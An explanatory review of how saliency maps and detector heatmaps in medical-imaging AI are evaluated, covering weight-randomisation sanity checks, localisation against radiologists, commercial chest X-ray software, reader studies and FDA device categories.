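A map can overlap a lesion even if it depends little on what the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test for this. The researcher makes a map, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and makes the map again for the same image. This erases what the network learned, so a map that describes the network should change a great deal. In the cascading version, the researcher randomises the last layer first and works back towards the input, comparing the maps at each step.

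If a model has two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its plain gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map. An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture, and its output doesn't depend on the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps closely resemble an edge detector's output.

The models tested included an Inception v3 network trained on everyday photographs. Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed when the weights did, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, yet a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers had been scrambled. This method multiplies gradients by the image's brightness values, so the image shows through even when the gradients are meaningless.

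In a second test, the researchers shuffle the training labels, train a new network until it has memorised them, and compare its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same when CT scans are paired with random diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Arun and colleagues ran the weight test on InceptionV3. They measured how alike the maps were with the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. They used a sensible cut-off, under which a method passed if its maps from the trained and fully scrambled networks were less alike, on average, than its maps of two different images from the trained network.

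| Method | Against average mask, pneumothorax | Against average mask, pneumonia | Weight test, pneumothorax | Weight test, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Worse | Worse | Fail | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | Worse | Worse | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Worse | Worse | Fail | Fail |
| Smooth integrated gradients | Worse | Worse | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | No clear difference | Worse | Pass | Pass |
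| Guided backpropagation | No clear difference | Worse | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No clear difference | Worse | Pass | Pass |
| XRAI | Better | Better | Fail | Fail |

XRAI localised best on both datasets but failed the weight test on both. After the weights were scrambled, its pneumothorax maps still had a similarity of 0.814 to the originals, well above the cut-off of 0.631. Both results are probably due to XRAI's first step, which divides the image into regions using only the image, not the network. Regions that follow visible structures help a map fit a lesion, and they keep their shapes when the weights are random.

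Grad-CAM localised less accurately than XRAI but passed the test of whether its maps depend on the model. Ranking these methods by localisation accuracy would therefore put XRAI first, even though its maps depend too little on the model, which is a serious fault in an explanation.

The team also scored the scrambled network's maps against the experts' pneumonia boxes. SmoothGrad and smooth integrated gradients overlapped the boxes better when the network was scrambled than when it was trained, so the classifier's training hadn't produced their overlap on these radiographs.

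However, some of the passes and fails deserve little weight because the margins were so small. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed with a similarity of 0.430 against a cut-off of 0.435, and guided backpropagation passed with 0.355 against 0.359. Plain gradients failed by 0.011. Guided backpropagation also fell below the cut-off only after every layer had been randomised, so its pass contradicts Adebayo and colleagues less than it appears to. Grad-CAM passed much more clearly on pneumonia, with 0.369 against 0.542.

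The results also depend on the similarity measure. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), an earlier short paper on the pneumonia images, used rank correlation and overlap with the boxes. On those measures, plain gradients and smooth integrated gradients barely responded to scrambling, though both passed the later test. Grad-CAM responded strongly and XRAI did not, as in the larger study, so those two findings are safer. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the cascading test itself.

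The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. A map can pass by changing whenever the weights change and still be wrong about what the network used. Grad-CAM can fail in this way in networks that don't end in global average pooling.

### Training the network twice

Arun and colleagues also tested whether a second network would produce the same map. They compared maps from two InceptionV3 networks trained on the same images from different random starting points (repeatability), and maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 (reproducibility).

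For pneumothorax, two U-Nets produced almost identical maps, with a similarity of 0.976. Among the attribution methods, XRAI came closest at 0.643, while SmoothGrad reached only 0.176. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, narrowly above RetinaNet's 0.802. This was the only time in the study that an attribution method outperformed a trained localiser. Similarity was usually lower between the two architectures than within one. The U-Nets' high score may be partly due to their maps being mostly blank, since two nearly empty images are bound to look alike.

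Repeatability is desirable in an output overlay, because if two U-Nets outline different areas for the same pneumothorax, at least one of them is wrong. But two classifiers can reach the same score from different evidence, one from the collapsed lung and the other from a chest tube, and faithful attribution maps should then disagree. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires the maps to match, but they treat some stability as an ideal trait.

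High repeatability can be a bad sign. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 for repeatability because it ignores the network. XRAI's maps may also depend little on the network's weights, which would explain both its first place for repeatability and its failure on the weight test.

Instability still matters to doctors. If a hospital retrains its software and the heatmap for the same patient moves while the score stays at 90%, a doctor has reason to doubt the first heatmap. The new model may reach its score differently, or the map may have been noise, and the similarity score can't distinguish between these explanations.

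### Radiologists as the yardstick

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared attribution maps with people rather than trained localisers. It tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ (which weights locations individually when combining gradients) and occlusion (which covers parts of the image and measures how the score changes). The classifiers were convolutional networks, and the test set was 668 radiographs from 500 patients at Stanford.

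Two radiologists outlined ten findings on these images to create the reference. Three others then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. This gave the study a human benchmark on two measures, intersection over union and the hit rate, which is how often the chosen point (or the map's hottest pixel) falls inside the reference outline. Researchers still use the dataset, which is called CheXlocalize. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), for example, compares language models that can read images with the dataset's radiologist and Grad-CAM results.

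Grad-CAM generally localised best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were generally the hardest to localise, as expected when a coarse grid is stretched over a large image. In 2026 Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap in hit rates, at most 0.575 for Grad-CAM and 0.888 for radiologists.

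The result varied by finding, and Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for consolidation and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), where even experts disagree about the borders. The comparison favoured the radiologists because they knew which findings were present before they started drawing, but it also favoured the maps by counting them only where the classifier had correctly detected the finding.

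The classifier recognised tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the saliency map's highest-valued pixel fell on a device only 35.5% of the time.

The mismatch can be even worse on three-dimensional scans. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, trained a 3D ResNet-50 to classify breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. A radiologist with five years' experience then judged 50 randomly chosen Grad-CAM maps from each dataset without knowing which method had made them. None of the 150 maps pointed to the core of the lesion, and only 37, none of them from the knee dataset, highlighted the right slice.

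A bad classifier can't fully explain the failure. The ResNet's AUC was only 0.69 on knees, but 0.91 on breasts and 0.92 on lung nodules. Grad-CAM hit none of the 50 lung nodules, even though the researchers had cropped each CT to a block centred on the nodule, so a dot in the middle of every block would have hit nearly all of them.

Müller-Franzes and colleagues' own model, a transformer that processes the scan slice by slice, did much better. Its attention maps, which show how much weight the network gives each slice and each patch, identified the right slice in 136 cases and the lesion core in 57. On knees, they identified the core in only 3 of 50 cases. The team measured localisation, though they describe the result as better explainability. They acknowledge relying on one radiologist's subjective yes-or-no judgements. The blinding may also have been weak, since the two kinds of map look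 different.

### From a map to a mask

Some researchers turn the attribution map into an outline or a box. This requires a threshold, because a heatmap has no sharp edge, and different thresholds produce different masks from the same map. In 2026, *BrainFusionNet* kept everything above 40% of the map's maximum, *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* used an activation threshold of 0.6 and drew a box around the largest hot region, and *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides* kept the hottest 20% of each image.

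A saliency map can score poorly just because its box is too large. Qiu found that the typical box from a class activation map had 5.92 times the area of the expert's box. Even if it is perfectly centred, such a box can't have an intersection over union above 1/5.92, or 0.17. For Grad-CAM, the typical ratio was 2.80, which limits the score to 0.36.

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, turned maps into tumour masks on brain MRI. They trained nine convolutional networks to tell three tumour types apart and chose the best, InceptionResNetV2, which was 96% accurate. They scored the masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

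Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Grad-CAM++ did best, with a mean Dice of 0.384, ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.248 and ScoreCAM, which doesn't use gradients, at 0.236. These scores are poor, and the way the team chose the threshold inflates them. For each test image, the program tried thresholds from the 70th to the 97th percentile of heat and kept the one that gave the best match to the true tumour mask. The best threshold ranged from the 71st to the 96th percentile. A hospital has no true mask for a new patient, so it couldn't choose a threshold this way, and one fixed in advance would probably do worse.

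The range of cut-offs also limits the Dice score possible for small tumours. At the 97th percentile, the mask covers about 3% of the image. If a tumour fills 1% of the image and the mask covers the whole tumour, the Dice score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5.

Nguezet and colleagues say that they aren't trying to compete with a U-Net, and that masks from heatmaps need no extra segmentation data, which would be an advantage because expert outlines are expensive. But their experiment did use such data, because their network had a second branch that learned to outline tumours from the true masks. That branch also produces its own output overlay, and it is hard to see why anyone who had that overlay would want a mask from the heatmap for localisation.

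One fairer way to set thresholds is to choose one per finding on the validation images and keep it for the test images, as Wienholt and colleagues did when they scored MedicalPatchNet and Grad-CAM on CheXlocalize. This still requires some expert outlines, but not the ones used for the final score.

Attribution maps sometimes localise well. *BrainFusionNet* reports a mean Dice of 0.817 for Grad-CAM on 400 brain MRI slices with gliomas, using its fixed 40% threshold, although about a quarter of the heat fell outside the tumour. The score may be high partly because large lesions suit a coarse map. Still, this result means that 0.384 is a result for one model and one set of scans, not a limit on attribution methods in general.

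### Is localisation the wrong test?

Arun and colleagues' study can be criticised for scoring attribution maps on how well they locate abnormalities, which they were not designed to do. If a classifier relies on the chest tube, a faithful map should mark the tube, but those pixels would count as errors in the study.

Arun and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that clinical researchers already use the maps for that job, which they call "a dangerous practice". They were right about the practice, and it has continued. The musculoskeletal study that draws boxes from Grad-CAM dates from October 2026, as does *ReViT-RF*, a lung tumour paper that uses overlap with experts' tumour outlines to assess how reliable its Grad-CAM explanations are. The histology paper is more careful. It uses Grad-CAM only as an additional explanation and trains a separate segmentation network to find tissue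 folds.

The reply makes a good case for the study's practical advice to train a detector or segmenter if the aim is to show where the disease is. It doesn't establish whether the maps work as explanations. The paper's main finding is that all eight methods failed at least one criterion, but those criteria include matching a U-Net and staying the same across separately trained networks, and a perfectly faithful map could fail both. Only the weight test directly checks whether a map depends on the model, and Grad-CAM passed it on both datasets.

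Arun and colleagues list the chest tube among their study's limitations, along with clues that have no single location. For instance, a radiograph taken with a portable machine suggests that the patient was too ill to walk to the X-ray department. This makes pneumonia more likely, but an expert would have no specific region to draw a box around.

Low scores like those in Saporta and colleagues' study can't show whether the map or the model is at fault. The same problem arises with the pituitary tumours in Akter and colleagues' study. A hospital would need to know which is at fault, because it should fix a bad model but stop using a bad map.

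A map that overlaps experts' boxes better can still be less faithful to the classifier. Qiu multiplied a classifier's class activation map by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch looks compared with 1,000 other radiographs and comes from a network trained without disease labels. Under strict criteria, the combined map overlapped the experts' boxes better than either Grad-CAM or the plain class activation map, although Qiu had developed it on the same boxes. When Qiu covered patches of the image to see which ones the classifier relied on, the combined map was the least faithful of the three.

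## A commercial chest X-ray detector whose heatmap is its output

Lunit INSIGHT CXR is commercial software that detects abnormalities on chest radiographs. It can mark them with a heatmap whose colours, from blue to red, show the software's confidence that there is an abnormality at each spot. The heatmap is therefore an output overlay, though a doctor could easily mistake it for a Grad-CAM map. Studies in which the software assists doctors evaluate a detector, so they have little bearing on attribution maps.

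### How Lunit trained the map

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm's development. Ridley (2019) identifies the algorithm as Lunit's in *AI outperforms physicians for interpreting chest x-rays*. Hwang, Park and colleagues used 54,221 normal radiographs and 35,613 that showed cancer in the lung, tuberculosis, pneumonia or pneumothorax. Radiologists checked the label of every image but marked the exact position of the abnormality on only 12,696 of the abnormal ones (35.6%).

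The convolutional network has five parallel classifiers, one for each of the four diseases and one for the presence of any of them. The team trained it with a classification loss, which penalised wrong labels on every image, and a localisation loss, which penalised wrong locations on the images that radiologists had marked. For a new radiograph, the network outputs the probability that the image is abnormal, along with maps that give a probability for each pixel.

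Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, explain how the score and the map are connected in a version of the product built on another network, ResNet-34. This version first produces a coarse grid of probabilities for each type of abnormality. If p(u,v) is the probability in cell (u,v), the score for the whole image is the highest value in the grid, on a scale from 0 to 100:

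score = 100 × max p(u,v)

A hypothetical example shows why the marked images matter. Suppose the network is training on a radiograph with a nodule. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to the nodule's cell and 0.6 to a cell containing the metal letter that indicates left or right. If the image has only a label, the loss depends only on the highest cell probability, so it is −log 0.6 = 0.51. The network can reduce this loss by raising the probability of the letter's cell, and the nodule's cell has no effect.

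If a radiologist has outlined the nodule, the localisation loss adds −log 0.3 = 1.20 for the nodule's cell and −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 for the letter's cell. Reducing this loss means raising the nodule cell's value and lowering the letter cell's. Normal radiographs with the same letter also help, because a high value in the letter's cell gives them a high score and so a high loss. But they can't help with a marker or a tube that appears mostly on abnormal images.

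The developers trained the map against locations for about a third of the abnormal images, and in the version that Yoo and colleagues describe, the score depends on the map. The last column of the sorting test decides how to classify the map, because Lunit presents it as the position of the abnormality. A red patch on healthy lung is therefore a false detection, even if it faithfully shows which cell produced the score.

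Yoo and colleagues call the technique "weakly supervised" localisation, a term for methods that learn locations from image labels, which is how the network uses the images without marks. MedicalPatchNet, which also builds its score from local scores, was trained only on such images.

Hwang and colleagues measured localisation on test radiographs from five sources in South Korea and France. They used a measure related to the AUC that credits a lesion only if the reader or software marks the right place. The software scored between 0.923 and 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Its confidence in a lesion was the highest pixel probability inside the experts' outline. A high score therefore shows that the map gave a high probability somewhere in the lesion, but a patch covering half the lung could score as well as a tight outline.

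### Fifteen physicians with and without the software

Hwang and colleagues then tested whether the software helps doctors. Five thoracic radiologists, five other radiologists and five physicians from outside radiology read the test radiographs from one hospital. In the first session, the doctors read every image unaided, marked any abnormality and said how confident they were. In the second, they reread every image with the software's output and could change their answers.

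| Readers | AUC unaided | AUC with software | Sensitivity unaided | Sensitivity with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians outside radiology | 0.814 | 0.904 | 69.9% | 83.5% |
| Radiologists | 0.896 | 0.939 | 81.2% | 89.3% |
| Thoracic radiologists | 0.932 | 0.958 | 87.6% | 92.4% |

All three groups improved, with the largest gain in the least specialised group. Specificity rose from 90.1% to 92.4% among the physicians outside radiology and barely changed in the other two groups, so the extra detections did not come from labelling more healthy people as ill.

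The study compared aided reading with unaided reading. Because no arm showed readers the probability without the map, the study can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the gain may also have come from looking at the images a second time.

On one radiograph, all 15 physicians missed a faint pneumonia in the left lung. Seven of them reported it after the software marked it with a probability of 0.371. The location probably helped, because with the probability alone they would have had to search both lungs again for a shadow they had already overlooked. The other eight looked at the marked spot and still did not report the pneumonia.

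The software was more accurate than any of the three groups (its AUC was 0.983), so it could have improved their answers without explaining anything. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the software "provides a reliable explanation", as Hwang and colleagues suggest it does.

### One detector's output drawn three ways

Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, kept the software's answer the same and changed only how the screen displayed it. They used version 2.0.3.0 of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which looks for nodules, pneumothorax and infiltration (hazy areas of the kind that pneumonia causes). It marks any finding with a confidence of at least 15%. The team drew these findings in three ways:

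- A closed line ran around the edge of the finding, with the confidence printed beside it as a number.
- A heatmap covered the finding, in red for high confidence and blue for low.
- A combined display showed the line, the number and the heatmap together.

The images were 249 radiographs from patients who had come to an emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. Every patient had a CT scan too, which a thoracic radiologist used to decide what the radiograph should show. By this standard, 162 radiographs were abnormal. Five trainee radiologists read the full set three times, with at least a month between sessions. The order of the three displays was random for each trainee and radiograph, so that any benefit of having seen an image before was spread across all three.

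| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees with closed line | 68.2% | 89.0–89.4% | 75.2% |
| Trainees with heatmap | 70.3% | 89.0–89.4% | 76.5% |
| Trainees with both | 71.5% | 89.0–89.4% | 77.0% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

The differences between the displays are small. Sensitivity was 3.3 percentage points higher with the combined display than with the closed line, which is about five of the 162 abnormal radiographs for each trainee. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the heatmap alone did not differ significantly from either of the other displays. Accuracy was also higher with the combined display than with the closed line (p = 0.037), but this result would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which lowers the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.017.

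Hong and colleagues think that colour may draw the eye to a finding, but that a doctor may ignore a pale blue patch, whereas a line looks the same at 20% confidence as at 90%. This matters because the software's confidence is not a well-calibrated probability of disease. The combined display would avoid the problem by using both colour and lines. Three of the five trainees preferred it overall, although the trainees also rated it the most tiring to look at.

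The heatmap and the line in this study show the same detections in different formats, so the heatmap's small advantage is no evidence that heatmaps explain anything. The study can't show how much the software helped, because it had no unaided arm. With only five trainees from one hospital, it also can't settle which display a hospital should choose.

Even with the combined display, the trainees' sensitivity was 13.1 points lower than the software's, a gap about four times the largest difference between displays. Hong and colleagues conclude that the trainees rejected many correct detections, and that getting readers to trust the software might matter as much as improving it.

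The software's specificity of 70.1% means that it raised a false alarm on about 26 of the 87 radiographs without a significant abnormality, while the trainees did so on nine or ten. They must have dismissed most of the software's false alarms as well as some of its correct detections. Accuracy was almost the same with and without a human reader, so the two kinds of rejection roughly cancelled out. If the trainees had trusted the software more, they would have found more lesions but also raised more false alarms, because they lacked a way to tell which marks were correct.

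### Whether a location is an explanation

Hong and colleagues write that detection software addresses the problem of explainability "relatively simply by highlighting the location of the detected object". They are right that a location gives a doctor something to check. If the software reports a nodule with 80% confidence but doesn't mark it, she has to search both lungs and may settle on a different shadow from the one the software found. A mark lets her go straight to the spot, compare it with last year's radiograph, and decide whether it is a nodule or a rib crossing a blood vessel.

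In the ResNet-34 version of Lunit's software, the map also fully explains one step of the calculation. The score is the highest value on the map, so anyone who can see the map knows which cell the score came from.

But the map doesn't show why that cell has a high value. The network may have responded to the nodule's round shape, its brightness or something next to it. Investigating this requires a separate attribution map, like the ones Spagnolo and colleagues computed for brain lesions.

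The gap could harm a patient if a detector had learned to locate a pneumothorax by relying on the chest tube that usually lies nearby. The overlay might mark exactly the right place, and any radiologist who checked it would agree. But the detector might miss a pneumothorax in patients who don't have a tube yet, and they need the software most. Neither the mark nor a high localisation score on radiographs with tubes would reveal the problem.

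The marks also don't show why the software missed a finding. If it misses a nodule, the screen shows an unmarked radiograph, and the reader can't tell whether the network gave the nodule a score of 14% or did not respond to it at all.

*Localization-adjusted diagnostic performance and assistance effect of a computer-aided detection system* (2022) also treats localisation accuracy as important to a model's interpretability, and reports it for another commercial detector on 1,050 radiographs. The Dice score was 0.691 for consolidation and 0.798 for pneumothorax. These are good scores for finding disease on a chest radiograph, and a hospital should want to know them before buying a detector, but a detector that relied on chest tubes could achieve them too.

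### Other detectors and other comparators

In a reader study in the same 2022 paper, six clinicians interpreted 461 radiographs with and without the software. On their own they missed 104 abnormalities, and with the software they caught 82 of these. The software's marks overlapped the experts' outlines better for the abnormalities the clinicians then caught (an average Dice of 0.602) than for those they still missed (0.366).

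This weakly suggests that an accurate location helps persuade a doctor. But large, obvious lesions are easier both to outline and to recognise, so the same pattern could appear even if the mark had no effect. Showing doctors the same lesions with accurate and inaccurate marks could separate the two explanations.

Lung cancer is a harder test because an early tumour can be a small shadow behind a rib. In *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues tested Lunit's software with five radiologists and three residents, who read 519 radiographs from 294 participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, a US trial that compared low-dose CT with chest radiography. Each reader read the images first unaided and then, four weeks later, with the software's heatmap.

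The residents became better at spotting cancer and recommended a CT scan for 70.2% of patients with a visible tumour, up from 54.7%. The radiologists detected no more tumours than before but raised fewer false alarms, and recommended CT for 11.7% of patients without cancer, down from 16.4%.

The heatmap does not necessarily explain the radiologists' improvement. The software draws no heatmap if the score is below 15, as it was in the team's published examples of radiologists withdrawing a false alarm. In those cases, the software's implicit prediction that the image contained no nodule helped them. A report that "AI heatmaps reduced unnecessary CT scans" would therefore misattribute the benefit.

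Lunit INSIGHT CXR does not always reduce false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026) found that young radiologists using it detected more abnormalities but had lower specificity. Version 3.110, described in *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, detects ten types of finding, whereas the version Hong and colleagues tested detected three. Results for one version and one group of readers may not hold for others.

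Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader*, tested nodule detection with nine radiologists and six other physicians on 300 radiographs from 40 US hospitals. Qure.ai probably made the software, as it includes the study in the evidence on its website. With the software, sensitivity rose from 72.8% to 83.5%, equivalent to each reader catching about 16 more of the 147 radiographs with nodules. Specificity barely changed, from 71.1% to 72.0%.

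Each reader in that study saw the radiograph unaided and then immediately again with the software, so only the aided reading benefited from the extra time. The six intensive-care doctors in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) read in the same order, with heatmaps the second time. A group that looked twice without software would show how much a second look helps on its own.

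In 2026, Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich got a less encouraging result from a design closer to ordinary practice. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, they used 1,200 consecutive patients instead of a set chosen to contain many abnormalities. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the cases once unaided and once with each of four commercial products, with 14 days between sessions.

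None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and pleural effusions (fluid around the lung), several pairings of radiologist and product did worse than the radiologist alone because false alarms increased. Three of the five radiologists became faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is worrying, and Lemke and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong.

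The mix of patients may partly explain why this result differs from that of Robert and colleagues. Nearly half of their radiographs contained a nodule, so the software had many to find. Among consecutive patients, most radiographs have no nodule, and each of these could produce a false alarm. EMJ doesn't name the four products or describe what they drew on the image, so the result isn't evidence for or against a particular kind of heatmap.

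| Study | Software | What readers saw | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Lunit's algorithm | Output overlay (probability map) | Unaided reading, which readers then revised |
| Hong and colleagues | Lunit INSIGHT CXR 2.0.3.0 | Output overlay in three styles | The other two styles |
| Yoo and colleagues, lung cancer | Lunit INSIGHT CXR | Output overlay (heatmap) | Unaided reading four weeks earlier |
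| Robert and colleagues | Probably Qure.ai's | Not specified | Unaided reading immediately before |
| Lemke and colleagues, as reported by EMJ | Four commercial products | Not specified | Unaided reading in a separate session |

None of these five studies had a prediction-only arm, so none of their gains can be credited to the map.

### What US rules allow the software to show

The legal category of a software product gives some indication of whether it will mark a radiograph. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates such products as medical devices, and three sections of the Code of Federal Regulations cover most of them.

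| Section | Type of software | May it mark a location? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 892.2070 | Medical image analyser | Yes, to direct attention to a possible abnormality, but not to recommend a diagnosis |
| 21 CFR 892.2090 | Detection and diagnosis software | Yes, and it may also characterise the finding |
| 21 CFR 892.2080 | Triage and notification software | No |

Triage software changes which patient a radiologist looks at first. It can alert her that a scan may show a collapsed lung, but it is not allowed to mark, highlight or direct her attention to a specific place in the original image, so she still has to find the abnormality herself. It is also not allowed to remove scans from her list.

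The restriction applies only to what the screen shows. A company could use a network like Lunit's for triage if it hid the probability map and used the score alone. The network would still have to calculate the map, because the score is the map's highest value.

Evidence about triage therefore can't replace evidence about marks. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 93,326 chest radiographs. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious images up the queue. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without this prioritisation, and the trial found no benefit from reordering the queue. Because the software's analysis was available in both arms, the trial did not test whether the analysis helped anyone read a radiograph.

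Under the rules for the two categories that allow marks, companies must test whether the device improves readers' performance. They can do this by comparing aided with unaided reading, which may be one reason so few companies add a prediction-only arm.

The categories also don't separate output overlays from attribution maps. A Grad-CAM patch on the original radiograph directs a doctor's attention to a part of the image just as a detector's outline does, so triage software isn't allowed to show either. Software in the other two categories is allowed to mark the image, but a hospital that buys it still has to ask the company how the software computes the marks.

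## Fracture and aneurysm tools with similar overlays made in different ways

Software for wrist fractures, hip fractures and brain aneurysms can mark scans with similar coloured patches, and in three reader studies doctors did better with the patches than without them. These studies are not three pieces of evidence that heatmaps help, because the wrist and aneurysm patches are output overlays. Only the hip patch is an attribution map, and the hip study can't show whether the map itself helped.

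### Where the patches come from

To build the wrist tool described in *Deep neural network improves fracture detection by clinicians*, Lindsey, Daluiski and colleagues (2018) had 18 senior orthopaedic surgeons annotate 135,409 radiographs. They used these annotations to train a network to detect and locate fractures. The heatmap is the network's direct prediction of where the bone is broken, so it is an output overlay.

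HeadXNet, the aneurysm tool, was also trained on marked locations. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Cerebral Aneurysms Using the HeadXNet Model*, Park, Chute and colleagues (2019) used CT angiograms, scans in which dye makes blood vessels stand out. A neuroradiologist outlined each aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) by hand on every slice that contained it. The network, a three-dimensional relative of the U-Net, trained on 611 scans and outputs a probability of aneurysm for every voxel. The display colours a voxel red if its probability is above 0.5.

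To build the hip tool described in *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) collected 3,605 pelvic radiographs and used patients' records to give each one a single label, fracture or no fracture. They trained a DenseNet-121 classifier on these labels, then ran Grad-CAM on it to produce the heatmap.

Readers could mistake a similar hip tool for a detector if they don't read the methods section carefully. Sato, Takegami and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence improves the accuracy of residents*, drew a rectangle around every fracture, but only to cut each radiograph into one half with the broken hip and one with the intact hip. They then trained an EfficientNet on one label per half. The network's heatmap comes from Grad-CAM, so it is an attribution map, even though the team knew where every fracture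 was.

### Three reader studies

| | Wrist fracture | Hip fracture | Brain aneurysm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Lindsey and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
| Training labels | Locations marked by surgeons | Fracture or no fracture | Outlines on each slice |
| What readers saw | Output overlay | Attribution map | Output overlay |
| Readers | About 40 emergency clinicians | 34 physicians, mostly surgeons | 8 clinicians, 6 of them radiologists |
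| Order | Each image unaided, then at once with the heatmap | All images unaided, then all with the heatmap | Random order, 14 days apart |
| Comparator | Unaided reading | Unaided reading | Unaided reading |
| Sensitivity | 80.8% to 91.5% | 95% to 99% (medians) | 83.1% to 89.0% |
| Specificity | 87.5% to 93.9% | 90% to 95% (medians) | 96.0% to 97.5% |

The aneurysm study has the best design. Some clinicians read the 115 scans first with the overlay and others first without it, so practice couldn't consistently favour one condition, though the balance wasn't perfect because five of the eight seem to have started unaided. The rises in sensitivity and in accuracy (from 89.3% to 93.2%) were statistically significant, but the rise in specificity could easily be due to chance.

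In the wrist study, only the aided reading benefited from a second look. The hip study has the same weakness and probably a memory effect too. Its doctors read 100 radiographs unaided and then read the same 100 in a new order with the heatmaps, and the paper mentions no washout period.

The tools can't be ranked by the size of their gains, because the clinicians in each study differed in how well they did without help. Half the doctors in the hip study already had a sensitivity of 95% or more on their own, so they had little room to improve, while the emergency clinicians in the wrist study were missing almost one fracture in five.

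None of the studies had an arm in which readers saw the model's prediction without the overlay. This hardly matters for judging whether HeadXNet helps, because readers saw its prediction only as a red patch. Knowing the location was probably a large part of the benefit, since scans in the dataset averaged 373 images and an aneurysm might appear on only a few. For the hip tool, the main claim about the heatmap remains untested without such an arm.

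### The verdict inside the hip heatmap

Cheng and colleagues argue that the heatmap helps physicians understand how the algorithm works. But the physicians who saw the heatmap almost certainly also learned the classifier's prediction from it.

When the team installed the system in three emergency departments, the screen showed the probability of a fracture beside the map. For the reader test, the paper mentions only "reference images" with the heatmap. Even so, if a heatmap appears only when the algorithm finds a fracture, a doctor can tell whether it found one without looking at where the heatmap is. *Application of a deep learning algorithm for detection and visualization* (Cheng, Ho and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same classifier, reports that normal radiographs had no heatmap. A later version of the system, HipGuide, showed no heatmap whenever the algorithm found no fracture,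 as Cheng, Chen and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture* (2020).

On one normal radiograph from the reader test, for example, 18 of the 34 doctors reported a fracture when they read alone, and only five did with the software. The paper presents this image as a disagreement between doctors and algorithm, so the algorithm presumably called it normal and put no patch on it. If so, 13 fewer doctors made the mistake with the software, even though its reference image had no patch to explain the result. More generally, a Grad-CAM patch can't account for an improvement on normal radiographs that have no patch.

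A yes-or-no verdict alone could produce a gain as large as the one in the study. The doctors' median accuracy rose from 90% to 96%, and the classifier's was 91%. Suppose a doctor is wrong on 10 of 100 radiographs and the classifier is wrong on nine, with two errors in common (the overlap is invented). They disagree on 15 radiographs. If the doctor looks again at those 15 and gets 13 right, she ends up with 96 correct answers.

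The three least experienced readers, doctors in their first years after medical school, raised their median accuracy from 70% to 91%, the same as the classifier's. They could have reached that figure by copying its verdicts, but three readers are too few to prove anything.

The same is true of the 15 medical students who trained with HipGuide. They averaged 75.7% on a first test and 88.9% a week later with the heatmaps. A student who answered "fracture" whenever a patch appeared would have scored about 91%. A week after that, without help, the students still averaged 84.9%, while a control group had risen from 75.9% to 78.7%. But the HipGuide group had also practised on an extra 100 radiographs, with the algorithm's verdict on each, so the trial can't show whether they learned from the position of the patches, the verdicts or the practice.

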